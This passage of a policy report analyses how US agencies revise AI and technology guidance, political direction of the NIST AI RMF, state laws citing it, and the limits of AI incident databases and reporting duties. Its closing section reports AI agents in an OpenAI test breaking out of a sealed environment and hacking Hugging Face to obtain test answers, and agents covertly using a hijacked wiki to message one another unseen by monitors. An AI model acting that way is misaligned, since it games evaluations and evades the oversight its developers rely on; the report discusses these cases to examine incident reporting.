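- **Manage** covers what to do about the risks. The team retrains the software without employment dates, repeats the test, and keeps a log of complaints after launch.

NIST calls the framework a "living document" and promises to review it regularly and to make a formal call for views no later than 2028. The first digit of the version number changes only for a major revision. NIST did not commit to a review after any particular accident or number of accidents, although it lists "documentation of risks based on empirical evidence of incidents" among the practices that make AI safer.

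### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024 to help organisations identify the risks specific to this technology, according to the agency's main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST cut the 13 risks and more than 400 suggested actions in the April draft to 12 risks and just over 200 actions in the final text.

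| Risk in the profile | Example | Subject named in the 2025 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Help with making a weapon | None |
| Confabulation | False statements that sound confident | None |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Encouragement of self-harm | None |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data used in training | None |
| Environmental impacts | Emissions from training large models | Climate change |
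| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups | Possibly DEI |
| Human-AI configuration | Users who trust a system too much | None |
| Information integrity | Disinformation on a large scale | Misinformation |
| Information security | Help with hacking | None |
| Intellectual property | Copies of protected works | None |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Fake sexual images of real people | None |
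| Value chain and component integration | Third-party parts that nobody checked | None |

NIST made incident disclosure one of the profile's four main themes. The profile suggests that organisations decide what an incident report must contain, record errors and near misses, and review how well they responded to each incident. It also says they should file any reports the law requires, and gives NHTSA's crash reporting for automated vehicles as one example. On near misses, NIST's voluntary guidance suggests more than NHTSA has required of carmakers.

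The profile contains little incident evidence. NIST relied mostly on research papers and some press reports. One of the few real events it includes is the spread of a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in May 2023. Unlike the FDA with infusion pumps, NIST did not count incidents by type, and it could hardly have done so. It acknowledged that there was no formal channel for reporting AI incidents and that public databases chose what to include by their own criteria, in some cases based on press coverage.

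### How much text is at stake

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the profile stayed in place. On 23 July his administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. NIST's online copy of the framework's *Executive Summary* now carries a notice that the plan tasked the agency with revising version 1.0 to "eliminate references to" the three subjects.

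The table shows where they occur. The first 16 pages of the framework contain its aims, its account of risk and most of the trustworthy characteristics.

| | First 16 pages | The 72 subcategories | Generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | The word does not occur | None | One of 12 risks |
| DEI | "Diversity" twice, "diverse" three times, "equity" once | Two on diverse teams | Touched on under bias |
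| Climate change | "Climate" does not occur; about ten mentions of the environment or planet | One on environmental impact | One of 12 risks |

The clearest target for revision is a category under Govern that asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". An appendix also lists specialists in those subjects among the people who may help design a system. Elsewhere, NIST recommends more generally that teams have a "diversity of experience, expertise, and backgrounds", and an editor could keep that phrase without promoting any policy on hiring.

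If NIST follows the instruction narrowly, it will rewrite perhaps a dozen sentences in a document of more than 40 pages. The opening chapters and the subcategories contain no passage on misinformation to delete. The instruction makes more sense if the White House also had the generative AI profile in mind, but NIST's notice mentions only version 1.0. Applying the instruction to the profile could lead NIST to remove two risks and the actions it suggests for them.

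"Equity" is close to fairness, so an official who read the order broadly and wanted to remove all trace of DEI might also cut the advice to compare a system's errors across groups. But in the 2020 Act, Congress told NIST to define fairness and bias. NIST could change the definitions, but it could not drop them without a new statute. Congress did not protect the passages on diverse teams or the environment in this way.

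### Free speech, neutrality and measured harm

The Action Plan puts the instruction under the heading of free speech and American values. The administration wrote that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". In a January 2025 order, Trump had already accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for censorship. On this view, a federal agency that advises companies to control misinformation encourages them to suppress lawful opinions, and what the agency counts as false will depend on its political leaders. The worry is reasonable even though NIST can't compel anyone, because companies often feel pressure to follow government advice.

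In an order on "woke AI", signed on the day of the Action Plan, Trump also cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Google had temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024 because of such errors. The errors were a real failure. Deleting the word "diversity" from NIST's advice would not have added a test for them, but a developer could have caught them by testing for accuracy, which version 1.0 already recommends.

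Measurements, some of them NIST's own, support keeping the advice on bias. In December 2019, during Trump's first term, the agency reported on 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. The size of the gap depended on the algorithm, so buyers could avoid the worst products by comparing them. An average error rate alone would have hidden these differences.

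These results support testing a system on different groups of people more than they support the passages on who should do the testing. NIST argues that diverse teams bring hidden assumptions into the open. This is plausible, and in the invented example it took a colleague who knew about parents' careers to suggest the right test. But NIST offers little evidence for the advice and cites no study at that point in the framework. The administration proposes to remove the advice without showing that it did harm.

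The two sides may be closer on misinformation than their vocabulary suggests. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged them not to vote in a primary election. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. How many people stayed at home because of the calls is hard to determine, but the deception was plain, and testing for cloned voices does not require judging political opinions. The Action Plan also recommends work on detecting fake evidence in court. NIST could therefore describe impersonation and forgery in neutral terms and keep most of the useful actions, whereas it would lose more of them by dropping the whole information integrity risk to remove one word.

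The stated reasons for the order and its date, six months after Trump's return to office, both suggest that the revision was politically directed. The Gemini episode may have helped start the campaign against "woke AI", but it doesn't match the passages NIST has to remove.

### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

NIST's institutions were renamed before the framework's text changed. Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models, and a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other bodies soon joined its work. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from a new agreement for consortium members and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". The Action Plan came four months later, so it extended a change of direction already under way at NIST.

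In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the consortium's name also lost the word "safety". The centre continued testing, and Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which also appear in the generative AI profile. It no longer covered the part of the institute's subject matter that overlapped with disputes about fairness and speech.

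A wider change of vocabulary came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that federal agencies must use the new term in websites, reports and policy documents from then on. The order defines the term to cover the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI, whereas most people in the field use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds.

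By the day after the order, NIST had renamed its topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), though the menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". In October the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, referred to NIST's testing centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some other agencies still used "AI".

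The order will probably affect more words in the next version of the framework, starting with its title, than the Action Plan's three subjects do. Nobody has suggested that the new term was chosen because of evidence about risk.

### The revision so far

NIST said on its main page for the framework in 2026 that version 1.0 "is being revised", but gave no date. Users kept working with the old text. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), which compares the framework with a separate set of AI controls, still used version 1.0 on 10 November, more than 15 months after the instruction to revise it.

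An editor could have made the narrow deletions in a few hours, so the delay must have another cause. NIST may be preparing a larger revision, which generative AI alone would justify. It may have other priorities, or it may be waiting for a settled definition of super intelligence. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose one. Under NIST's own rules, the agency would number the new version "1.1" if it regards the changes as minor and "2.0" if it has done more than delete text.

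Meanwhile, NIST has added guidance around the framework. On 7 April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would point operators of services such as power and water to specific practices for managing risk. In August it opened a 60-day comment period on TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. Both documents are useful for judging whether a system works, and NIST did not have to wait for the argument over DEI to be settled before releasing them.

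The Action Plan also led NIST to work on AI incidents. In May 2026 the agency held a workshop on managing them, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice of the resulting report, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST listed several areas for future work, including updated guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, resources for model developers, and better information sharing. In October its testing centre joined the NSA and other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for such incidents. The White House therefore used the same plan to tell NIST to delete text for political reasons and to start work that could produce evidence for later revisions.

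Some changes are not reflected in a version number. In January 2025, NIST recommended a State Department guide to AI and human rights on the framework's web page, according to a copy kept by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts (NIST, 2025). The 2026 page does not mention the guide. NIST promised to log every change to the framework in a version control table, but that promise does not cover the links on the web page, through which many readers will find the framework.

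### Laws and contracts that cite the framework

State legislators have given the AI RMF some legal force. Under the Texas law on AI governance, in effect since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with "the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law of 2024, which the state later postponed, likewise referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF. Montana uses similar wording for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

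With such wording, a federal edit can change the effect of a state law without a vote in the state. If NIST removed information integrity from the profile, a Texas company could stop testing its chatbot for fabricated news and still claim the defence, though its other duties under state law would stay the same. If NIST added to the profile instead, the defence would be harder to qualify for.

Some state courts have held that a legislature may adopt a federal text as it stands but may not adopt future changes in advance, because that would give away its power to make law. A company in such a state might argue that the July 2024 profile is the version that applies. Most companies will have an easier option, because these state laws also accept other recognised frameworks, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

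If NIST issued a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework", a court would have to decide whether it was the latest version of the document that the state law names. It would probably count as one if NIST presented it as a successor. Dickey expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which may cover the same systems in some settings but not in others.

Whether a revision of the framework changes a supplier's contractual duties depends on the wording of the contract. Suppose a hospital bought a scheduling system in 2024 and the supplier promised to follow "NIST AI RMF 1.0". The supplier must still do what version 1.0 recommends, including assessing environmental impact, even if NIST later revises the framework. If the supplier promised to follow the framework "as amended", its duties change with the text. If the contract refers only to "the NIST AI RMF", the parties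 may dispute which version they meant. Wiley notes that the September order does not alter existing contracts.

The framework can also matter to companies that never agreed to follow it. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned in January that another draft NIST profile, on cybersecurity and AI, could become "a de facto benchmark" for regulators and people who sue. The same could happen with the AI RMF. A rejected applicant suing the retailer might argue that any careful employer would have tested the software on different groups, and cite NIST's advice to do so. If NIST deleted that advice, the applicant could still cite version 1.0 for software launched while it was current, but would have a weaker argument about software launched later.

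## What sets off a revision: the series compared

Under the counting rules below, the three agencies issued 13 revisions in the four series between February 2014 and early December 2026. Five came within a year of a change in the president's party, compared with about three expected by chance. The difference is too small to show that new administrations set off revisions, and the FDA issued four of the five between August 2025 and January 2026.

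### Thirteen revisions

The count depends on what one accepts as a revision. The rules are:

- A revision is a final text that replaces or amends an earlier text in the series. Drafts, cover notes and unfinished revisions don't count, and neither do separate new documents, such as NIST's generative AI profile.
- A first final edition counts only if the agency used it to reverse a position in a published draft.
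- The FDA series covers guidance on software submissions, production software, decision support, wellness products and change control plans.
- Months run from the January in which the presidency last changed parties.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support is hard to classify because only drafts came before it, so it could be called a first edition. The table includes it because the FDA withdrew an offer, made in the 2019 draft, to leave some low-risk software alone, and a developer who had planned around that draft would have noticed the change. The table excludes the FDA's 2014 pump guidance, which completed a draft without a comparable reversal. This exclusion matters because the pump guidance is the strongest candidate for regulatory learning in the FDA series.

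| Revision | Date | Months since change of party | Stated reason or purpose | Incident evidence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS 2.0 | Sept 2017 | 8 | Public comments, fewer barriers | Williston crash, not named | Biden kept it; NHTSA is now drafting a successor |
| Cybersecurity Framework 1.1 | Apr 2018 | 15 | User feedback | No attack cited | NIST built on it in 2.0 |
| AV 3.0 | Oct 2018 | 21 | Wider scope, including trucks and transit | Tempe crash, not given as a reason | Extended in AV 4.0 |
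| AV 4.0 | Jan 2020 | 36 | American leadership | Tempe crash, not given as a reason | Biden left it alone |
| AV Comprehensive Plan | Jan 2021 | 48 | Transparency, modern rules | None known | Biden left it alone |
| FDA decision support | Sept 2022 | 20 | Automation bias | One research paper, no injury count | Partly reversed in 2026 |
| FDA software submissions | 2023 | 24–35 | New technology and standards | None known | Still in use |
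| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Feb 2024 | 37 | User feedback, wider audience | SolarWinds attack, not given as a reason | Still in use |
| FDA change control plans | Aug 2025 | 7 | Update of the 2024 text | None known | Too early to tell |
| FDA production software | Sept 2025 | 8 | Update of part of the 2002 text | None known | Too early to tell |
| FDA decision support | Jan 2026 | 12 | Less regulation, more innovation | No new evidence cited | Too early to tell |
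| FDA wellness products | Jan 2026 | 12 | Less regulation, more innovation | No new evidence cited | Too early to tell |
| National AV strategy ("AV 5.0") | Sept 2026 | 20 | Safety, certainty, innovation | Crash reports since 2021 | Too early to tell |

No agency appears to have given incidents as its main reason in any of the 13 cases. The FDA came closest in 2022, when it justified its rules with a safety concern but had no count of injuries.

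Reversals are also rarer than the political rhetoric suggests. The other party has taken power since each of the first eight revisions, but it has partly reversed only one of them. ADS 2.0 itself partly reversed the 2016 policy. Otherwise, new leaders have mostly left their predecessors' texts alone or built on them.

### A timing test

The presidency changed parties in January 2017, 2021 and 2025. Of the 13 revisions, 5 (38%) came within a year after a change and 6 (46%) within 18 months. If revision dates are unrelated to elections, these shares should be about 23% and 35%, because the two windows cover 36 and 54 of the 155 months from February 2014 to December 2026.

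If each revision independently has a 23.2% chance of landing in the one-year window, the binomial formula gives the probability that exactly *k* of the 13 land there as C(13, *k*) × 0.232^*k* × 0.768^(13−*k*), where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* revisions from 13. Adding the results for every *k* from 5 to 13 gives a 16% chance that randomly scattered dates would look at least this political.

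Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Choice | Revisions in window | Expected by chance | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 of 13 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 18 months | 6 of 13 | 4.5 | 28% |
| 21 months | 9 of 13 | 5.3 | 4% |
| One year, without the 2022 decision-support text | 5 of 12 | 2.8 | 12% |
| One year, with the two FDA texts of January 2026 as one | 4 of 12 | 2.8 | 30% |
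| One year, FDA only | 4 of 6 | 1.4 | 3% |
| One year, without the FDA | 1 of 7 | 1.6 | 84% |

Three revisions fall in the 20th or 21st month, so a researcher who chose a 21-month window after looking at the dates could report a striking result. No window length is obviously correct, because new leaders can hurry or stop a finished draft within weeks but may take two years to produce a new document.

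The choice of date can also affect the result. The FDA published its decision-support revision on 6 January 2026, two weeks before the one-year window closed, and corrected it on 29 January, nine days after the window closed. With the later date, only 4 of the 13 revisions fall in the window, and the probability rises to 36%.

The choice of series matters even more. Without the FDA, the vehicle and NIST series show no clustering. The FDA also publishes other software guidance, such as its policy on mobile medical apps, and a longer list could strengthen or erase the pattern. Not all four FDA revisions in the window are political. The agency kept the same basic approach when it reissued its guidance on change control plans, and the production guidance replaced one section of a technical document from 2002. The two texts of 6 January have a much clearer link to new leadership, but both may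 result from a single decision.

One of the five revisions came in Trump's first year in office, four came in the first year of his second term, and none came in Biden's first year. We therefore can't tell from this record whether new administrations generally revise guidance or whether the pattern is specific to one administration at one agency.

With so few revisions, the test can neither establish nor rule out a political effect on their timing. At least 7 of the 13 would have to fall in the one-year window for the probability of getting that many by chance to drop below 5%, a common threshold in statistics. Even if politics raised each revision's chance of landing there from 23% to 40%, 13 revisions would reach that threshold less than a quarter of the time.

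The dates are also misleading in individual cases. ADS 2.0 counts towards the political explanation, even though NHTSA had promised before the election to publish a new version by about that time. The White House's instruction to revise the AI RMF is one of the clearest examples of political direction in the four series, but it doesn't count because NIST has not issued the new text.

### Singapore, where the governing party has not changed

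The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the country's AI guidance offers a comparison in which the governing party did not change. Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), released a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition in January 2020.

The second edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), opens with a dated table of changes, which makes it easier to follow than most of the US documents. The PDPC added examples from industry and measures on robustness (whether a system copes with unexpected inputs) and reproducibility (whether others can get the same results). It advised organisations to consider how serious and reversible a harm would be when deciding how closely people should supervise an AI system. It also became more cautious about audits, explaining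 that an organisation needs to audit an algorithm only when a regulator asks. The table of changes lists no accident or complaint. The foreword credits the experience of organisations that had adopted AI, and discussions in expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Singapore's later editions followed the arrival of new kinds of AI. The country opened a draft on generative AI for comment in January 2024 and published the final version on 30 May, according to Privacy World's *Singapore Publishes Generative AI Model Governance Framework* (2024). The final version, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), covers nine subjects, including incident reporting. In January 2026 the government launched an edition on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks, according to the digital ministry's *Singapore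 Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It updated that edition four months later. *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, attributes the update to industry feedback on subjects such as systems with several agents and automation bias.

A country can revise its guidance often without a change of governing party, responding to users and new technology while citing few incidents. Singapore launched three of its guidance texts at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The forum meets each January, which explains the timing of those launches better than any event in AI safety.

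Singapore also shows how easily a timing test can go wrong. The draft of its generative AI edition had been public since January 2024, before Lawrence Wong became prime minister on 15 May. The final edition came out 15 days after he took office, so a test that compared only those two dates could wrongly treat it as the work of a new leader.

### What larger studies have found

Thirteen revisions are too few to show much, but Raso's *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010) examined hundreds of guidance documents from across the US government. According to a review of the study in the law journal Jotwell, legal scholars had long suspected that agencies used guidance to avoid the burden of making regulations. Raso looked for signs that they did so strategically.

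Raso compared the number of guidance documents with the number of binding rules that five agencies, including the FDA, issued between 1996 and 2006. The ratio of guidance to rules rose from 3.5 in a president's first year to 11.4 in the third, then fell to 2.3 in the eighth. The fall is the opposite of what would be expected if officials who were running out of time turned to guidance because they could finish it quickly, although the figures for the seventh and eighth years come only from Bill Clinton's presidency. The low first-year ratio also does not support the idea that new administrations begin with a burst of guidance.

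Raso then looked at what happened after George W. Bush succeeded Clinton in 2001. If guidance carried partisan policy, Bush's appointees had good reason to change it and could do so easily. By August 2008, they had modified 103 of the 723 significant guidance documents then in effect. Raso gives the share as 11.8%, but 103 of 723 is 14%.

The Department of Transportation made more than half of the modifications, changing 69 of its 124 documents. Nearly all of the aviation regulator's changes concerned aircraft safety standards. Most of these followed findings by inspectors or airlines, so a large number of them probably reflect regulatory learning. Outside Transportation, Bush's appointees had modified only 34 of 599 documents, or 6%.

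These figures probably understate political change. Raso worked from lists of documents still in effect, so guidance that Bush's officials had simply withdrawn would not appear in them. The lists also left out the FDA and the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. Presidents may also treat guidance differently now than they did before 2008. Still, the aviation changes show that an agency can regularly revise guidance in response to safety findings, and that many of these revisions attract no political attention.

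Fritsch, Kamkhaji and Radaelli (2017), in *Explaining the content of impact assessment in the United Kingdom*, studied 517 official assessments of proposed policies from 2005 to 2011, a period that included a change of governing party, to explain why the analysis in them changed over time. Their results suggest that departments' experience and capacity mattered, that written guidelines had a moderate effect, and that an oversight body improved officials' learning. The effect of elections seemed to depend on the context in which parties fought them.

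That last finding is a reason not to treat all changes of administration alike. But the study measured only the analysis, and better analysis doesn't necessarily lead to a different policy.

Newer US counts come from groups that favour less regulation. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* reports that the number of federal guidance documents grew by 46% between autumn 2020 and summer 2022, to almost 110,000. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports about 70,000 in 2025, down from 108,000 a year earlier. Crews compiled the 2025 figure from what remained of agencies' online databases, so missing web pages may explain part of the drop. Neither total shows how many existing documents agencies revised, or why.

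### The rules for guidance change too

In October 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13891, *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents*. It told agencies to put all their guidance in searchable databases, state that it does not bind the public, and let people petition for changes. For significant guidance, such as a document likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year, agencies normally had to take comments for at least 30 days and get a senior official's approval. Trump argued that companies often could not find guidance and might fear punishment for ignoring it, which is close to what Parrillo's interviewees described.

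Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, saying that agencies needed flexibility to deal with national problems (White House, *Revocation of Certain Executive Orders Concerning Federal Regulation*, 2021). According to Crews, 32 departments and agencies had adopted procedures under Trump's order, and at least 22 repealed them under Biden, including the departments that contain NHTSA and the FDA. Crews lists no repeal by the Department of Commerce, which contains NIST. In January 2025, Trump issued an order revoking Biden's (Federal Register, 2025).

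The Department of Transportation, whose procedures cover NHTSA, went round the full circle:

| Date | Action | Months since change of party | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Adopted | 35 | Put internal procedures in one public place |
| April 2021 | Rescinded | 3 | Mostly duplicated internal procedures; could slow new regulations |
| April 2026 | Restored | 15 | One public source is clearer; any delay would be minimal |

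The department first adopted the procedures in *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2019). It repealed them without a comment period in a 2021 rule of the same title, explaining that they concerned its internal operations. It restored them in a 2026 rule, also of the same title, after inviting comments and receiving 18, most of them supportive.

Evidence could help settle the disagreement over delay. The department could have compared how long it took to issue guidance with and without the procedures. In 2026 it relied on "past practice" but gave no figures, and the original rule had been in effect for only 15 months. The department was more direct about the political reason, writing that the existing procedures were "inconsistent with current departmental and Administration policy". In the 2021 rule, it had listed "changes in Administration policy" as grounds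 for reviewing its remaining procedures.

Daily practice may have changed less than these reversals suggest. In 2021 the department deleted the formal right to petition for changes to guidance but said it would still accept such petitions. The same official was the contact for all three rules.

The restored procedures could still affect the next vehicle guidance. NHTSA must now make a good-faith estimate of what a guidance document will cost the companies that follow it. One commenter wanted the department to do a full economic analysis of all guidance and issue it only if the benefits exceeded the costs, except where safety was urgent. The department declined. It said the cost estimate already strikes a balance, because guidance imposes no direct costs but companies may incur some when they use it. NHTSA will therefore have to estimate what a chapter on emergency scenes would cost developers,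 but not its benefits, such as the ambulance delays it might prevent.

### What differs between the series

The four series differ in several ways at once:

| | Vehicle policy | Cybersecurity Framework | AI RMF | FDA software guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dispute | How far to restrain testing | Measurement and audits | Bias, misinformation, climate | Which software to regulate |
| Statutory footing | General safety powers | 2014 Act | 2020 Act | Device law, amended in 2016 and 2022 |
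| Who drafts | NHTSA, the department, once a White House council | NIST, with users | NIST, with users; White House instructions since 2025 | FDA staff and leadership |
| Incident data | Compulsory crash reports since 2021 | No compulsory reports to NIST | No formal reporting channel | Reports on devices, not on exempt software |
| Revisions counted | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Four series that differ in four ways are too few to isolate the effect of each difference. Comparisons within a single agency or administration are more useful because they hold more factors constant.

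NIST drafted both frameworks with a similar structure and lacks systematic incident data for both. Each also has a statute behind it, which protects a framework's existence better than its wording. Yet the White House ordered deletions from only one of them, most likely because the parties disagree far more about its subject matter.

It can protect more when Congress settles the disputed point, as Congress did for the FDA's change control plans but not for decision support.

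The vehicle series shows that drafters influence the purpose of the guidance. That purpose shifted gradually between versions 2.0 and 4.0 as the drafters changed, even though the president stayed the same.

Incident data have the weakest link to the timing of revisions. The FDA wrote its pump guidance within a year of the last incident it counted, but NHTSA had five years of mandatory crash reports before it reopened ADS 2.0.

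## What AI incident reports can and cannot show

Agencies that write guidance on AI in general have much weaker data than NHTSA gets from crash reports. Two public databases collect incidents mostly from the news. A few new laws require developers to report the most serious incidents to officials, but officials have not yet published any counts.

### Two public databases

A US nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit an incident, which the editors define as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors sent in an article they had read about an incident.

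The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically takes its stories from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the stories into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.

Both databases are public, and neither sets a deadline for reports. In mid-November 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, while the numbering in the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached at least 1,828. Much of that gap comes from how the two databases count. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. The AIID lists this as one incident with 12 reports. The OECD monitor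 has at least two entries for it, one from July about OpenAI alone and one from August that adds Meta, Anthropic and an investigation by the state of Alabama.

Duplicates can distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can appear as a new event.

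The hazard category is even looser. In November 2026 it included a warning about superintelligence by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others at a summit in Dublin, and India's funding of a surveillance satellite network. An agency that reviewed its guidance whenever the number of hazards rose would be responding partly to public statements like the Dublin warning.

### Legal duties to report

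The European Union has two reporting duties. One, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents. These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

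The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But amendments that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The postponed part of the Act includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little to apply to until those dates.

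The second duty, in Article 55, covers the most capable general-purpose models and is already in force. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also accept fixed deadlines.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. They share a definition of "critical safety incident" with an Illinois law, SB 315.

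| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Frontier developers; the public may also report |
| What counts | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
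| Deadline | Usually 15 days | Under the code, 5 days for security breaches and 15 for serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for the gravest risks | 72 hours |
| Who sees reports | National authorities, sometimes the AI Office | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, which may share them within government | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | In practice from December 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
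| Published count | None | None | First summary due 1 January 2027 | None |

The California reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature and the governor may see them, possibly with parts blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, according to the National Law Review. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may be very short, because the state laws set a high threshold for what must be reported.

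*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how high the threshold for mandatory reporting is under the state laws. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and it is hard to say whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or just using every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report.

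It is also unsettled which AI incidents companies must report under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to a gap for unreleased models, because the Article 55 duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible for the attack.

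The wiki in that headline exposed a different weakness: a company can't report an incident it hasn't detected. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language site for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts, and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected it. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when.

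*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU. So even a well-placed regulator, with a reporting duty in force for over a year, lacked a reliable count.

### Press attention

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must get through before it reaches a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If each filter let through 70% of the incidents that reached it, only about 12% of incidents would reach the database.

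Incident databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. A chatbot response that shocks an American user and goes viral is much more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on three public repositories and concluded that they favour sudden, alarming events. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event to report.

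A company's fame also affects how many of its incidents are reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, found that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking firms. It left out OpenAI, which did not file with the regulator, but noted that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products may be unusually harmful, or they may just attract an unusual number of users and journalists.

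Editors' choices also affect how many incidents a database records. The AIID added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, going by the numbers in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). It added 148 from May to July 2026 and at least 210 in the next three and a half months, so the monthly rate rose by nearly 80% in about a year. But Atherton (2026), who edits the database, warns against treating such numbers as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Another of the 148 concerns an earthquake alert that failed in February 2023, more than three years before the incident was added.

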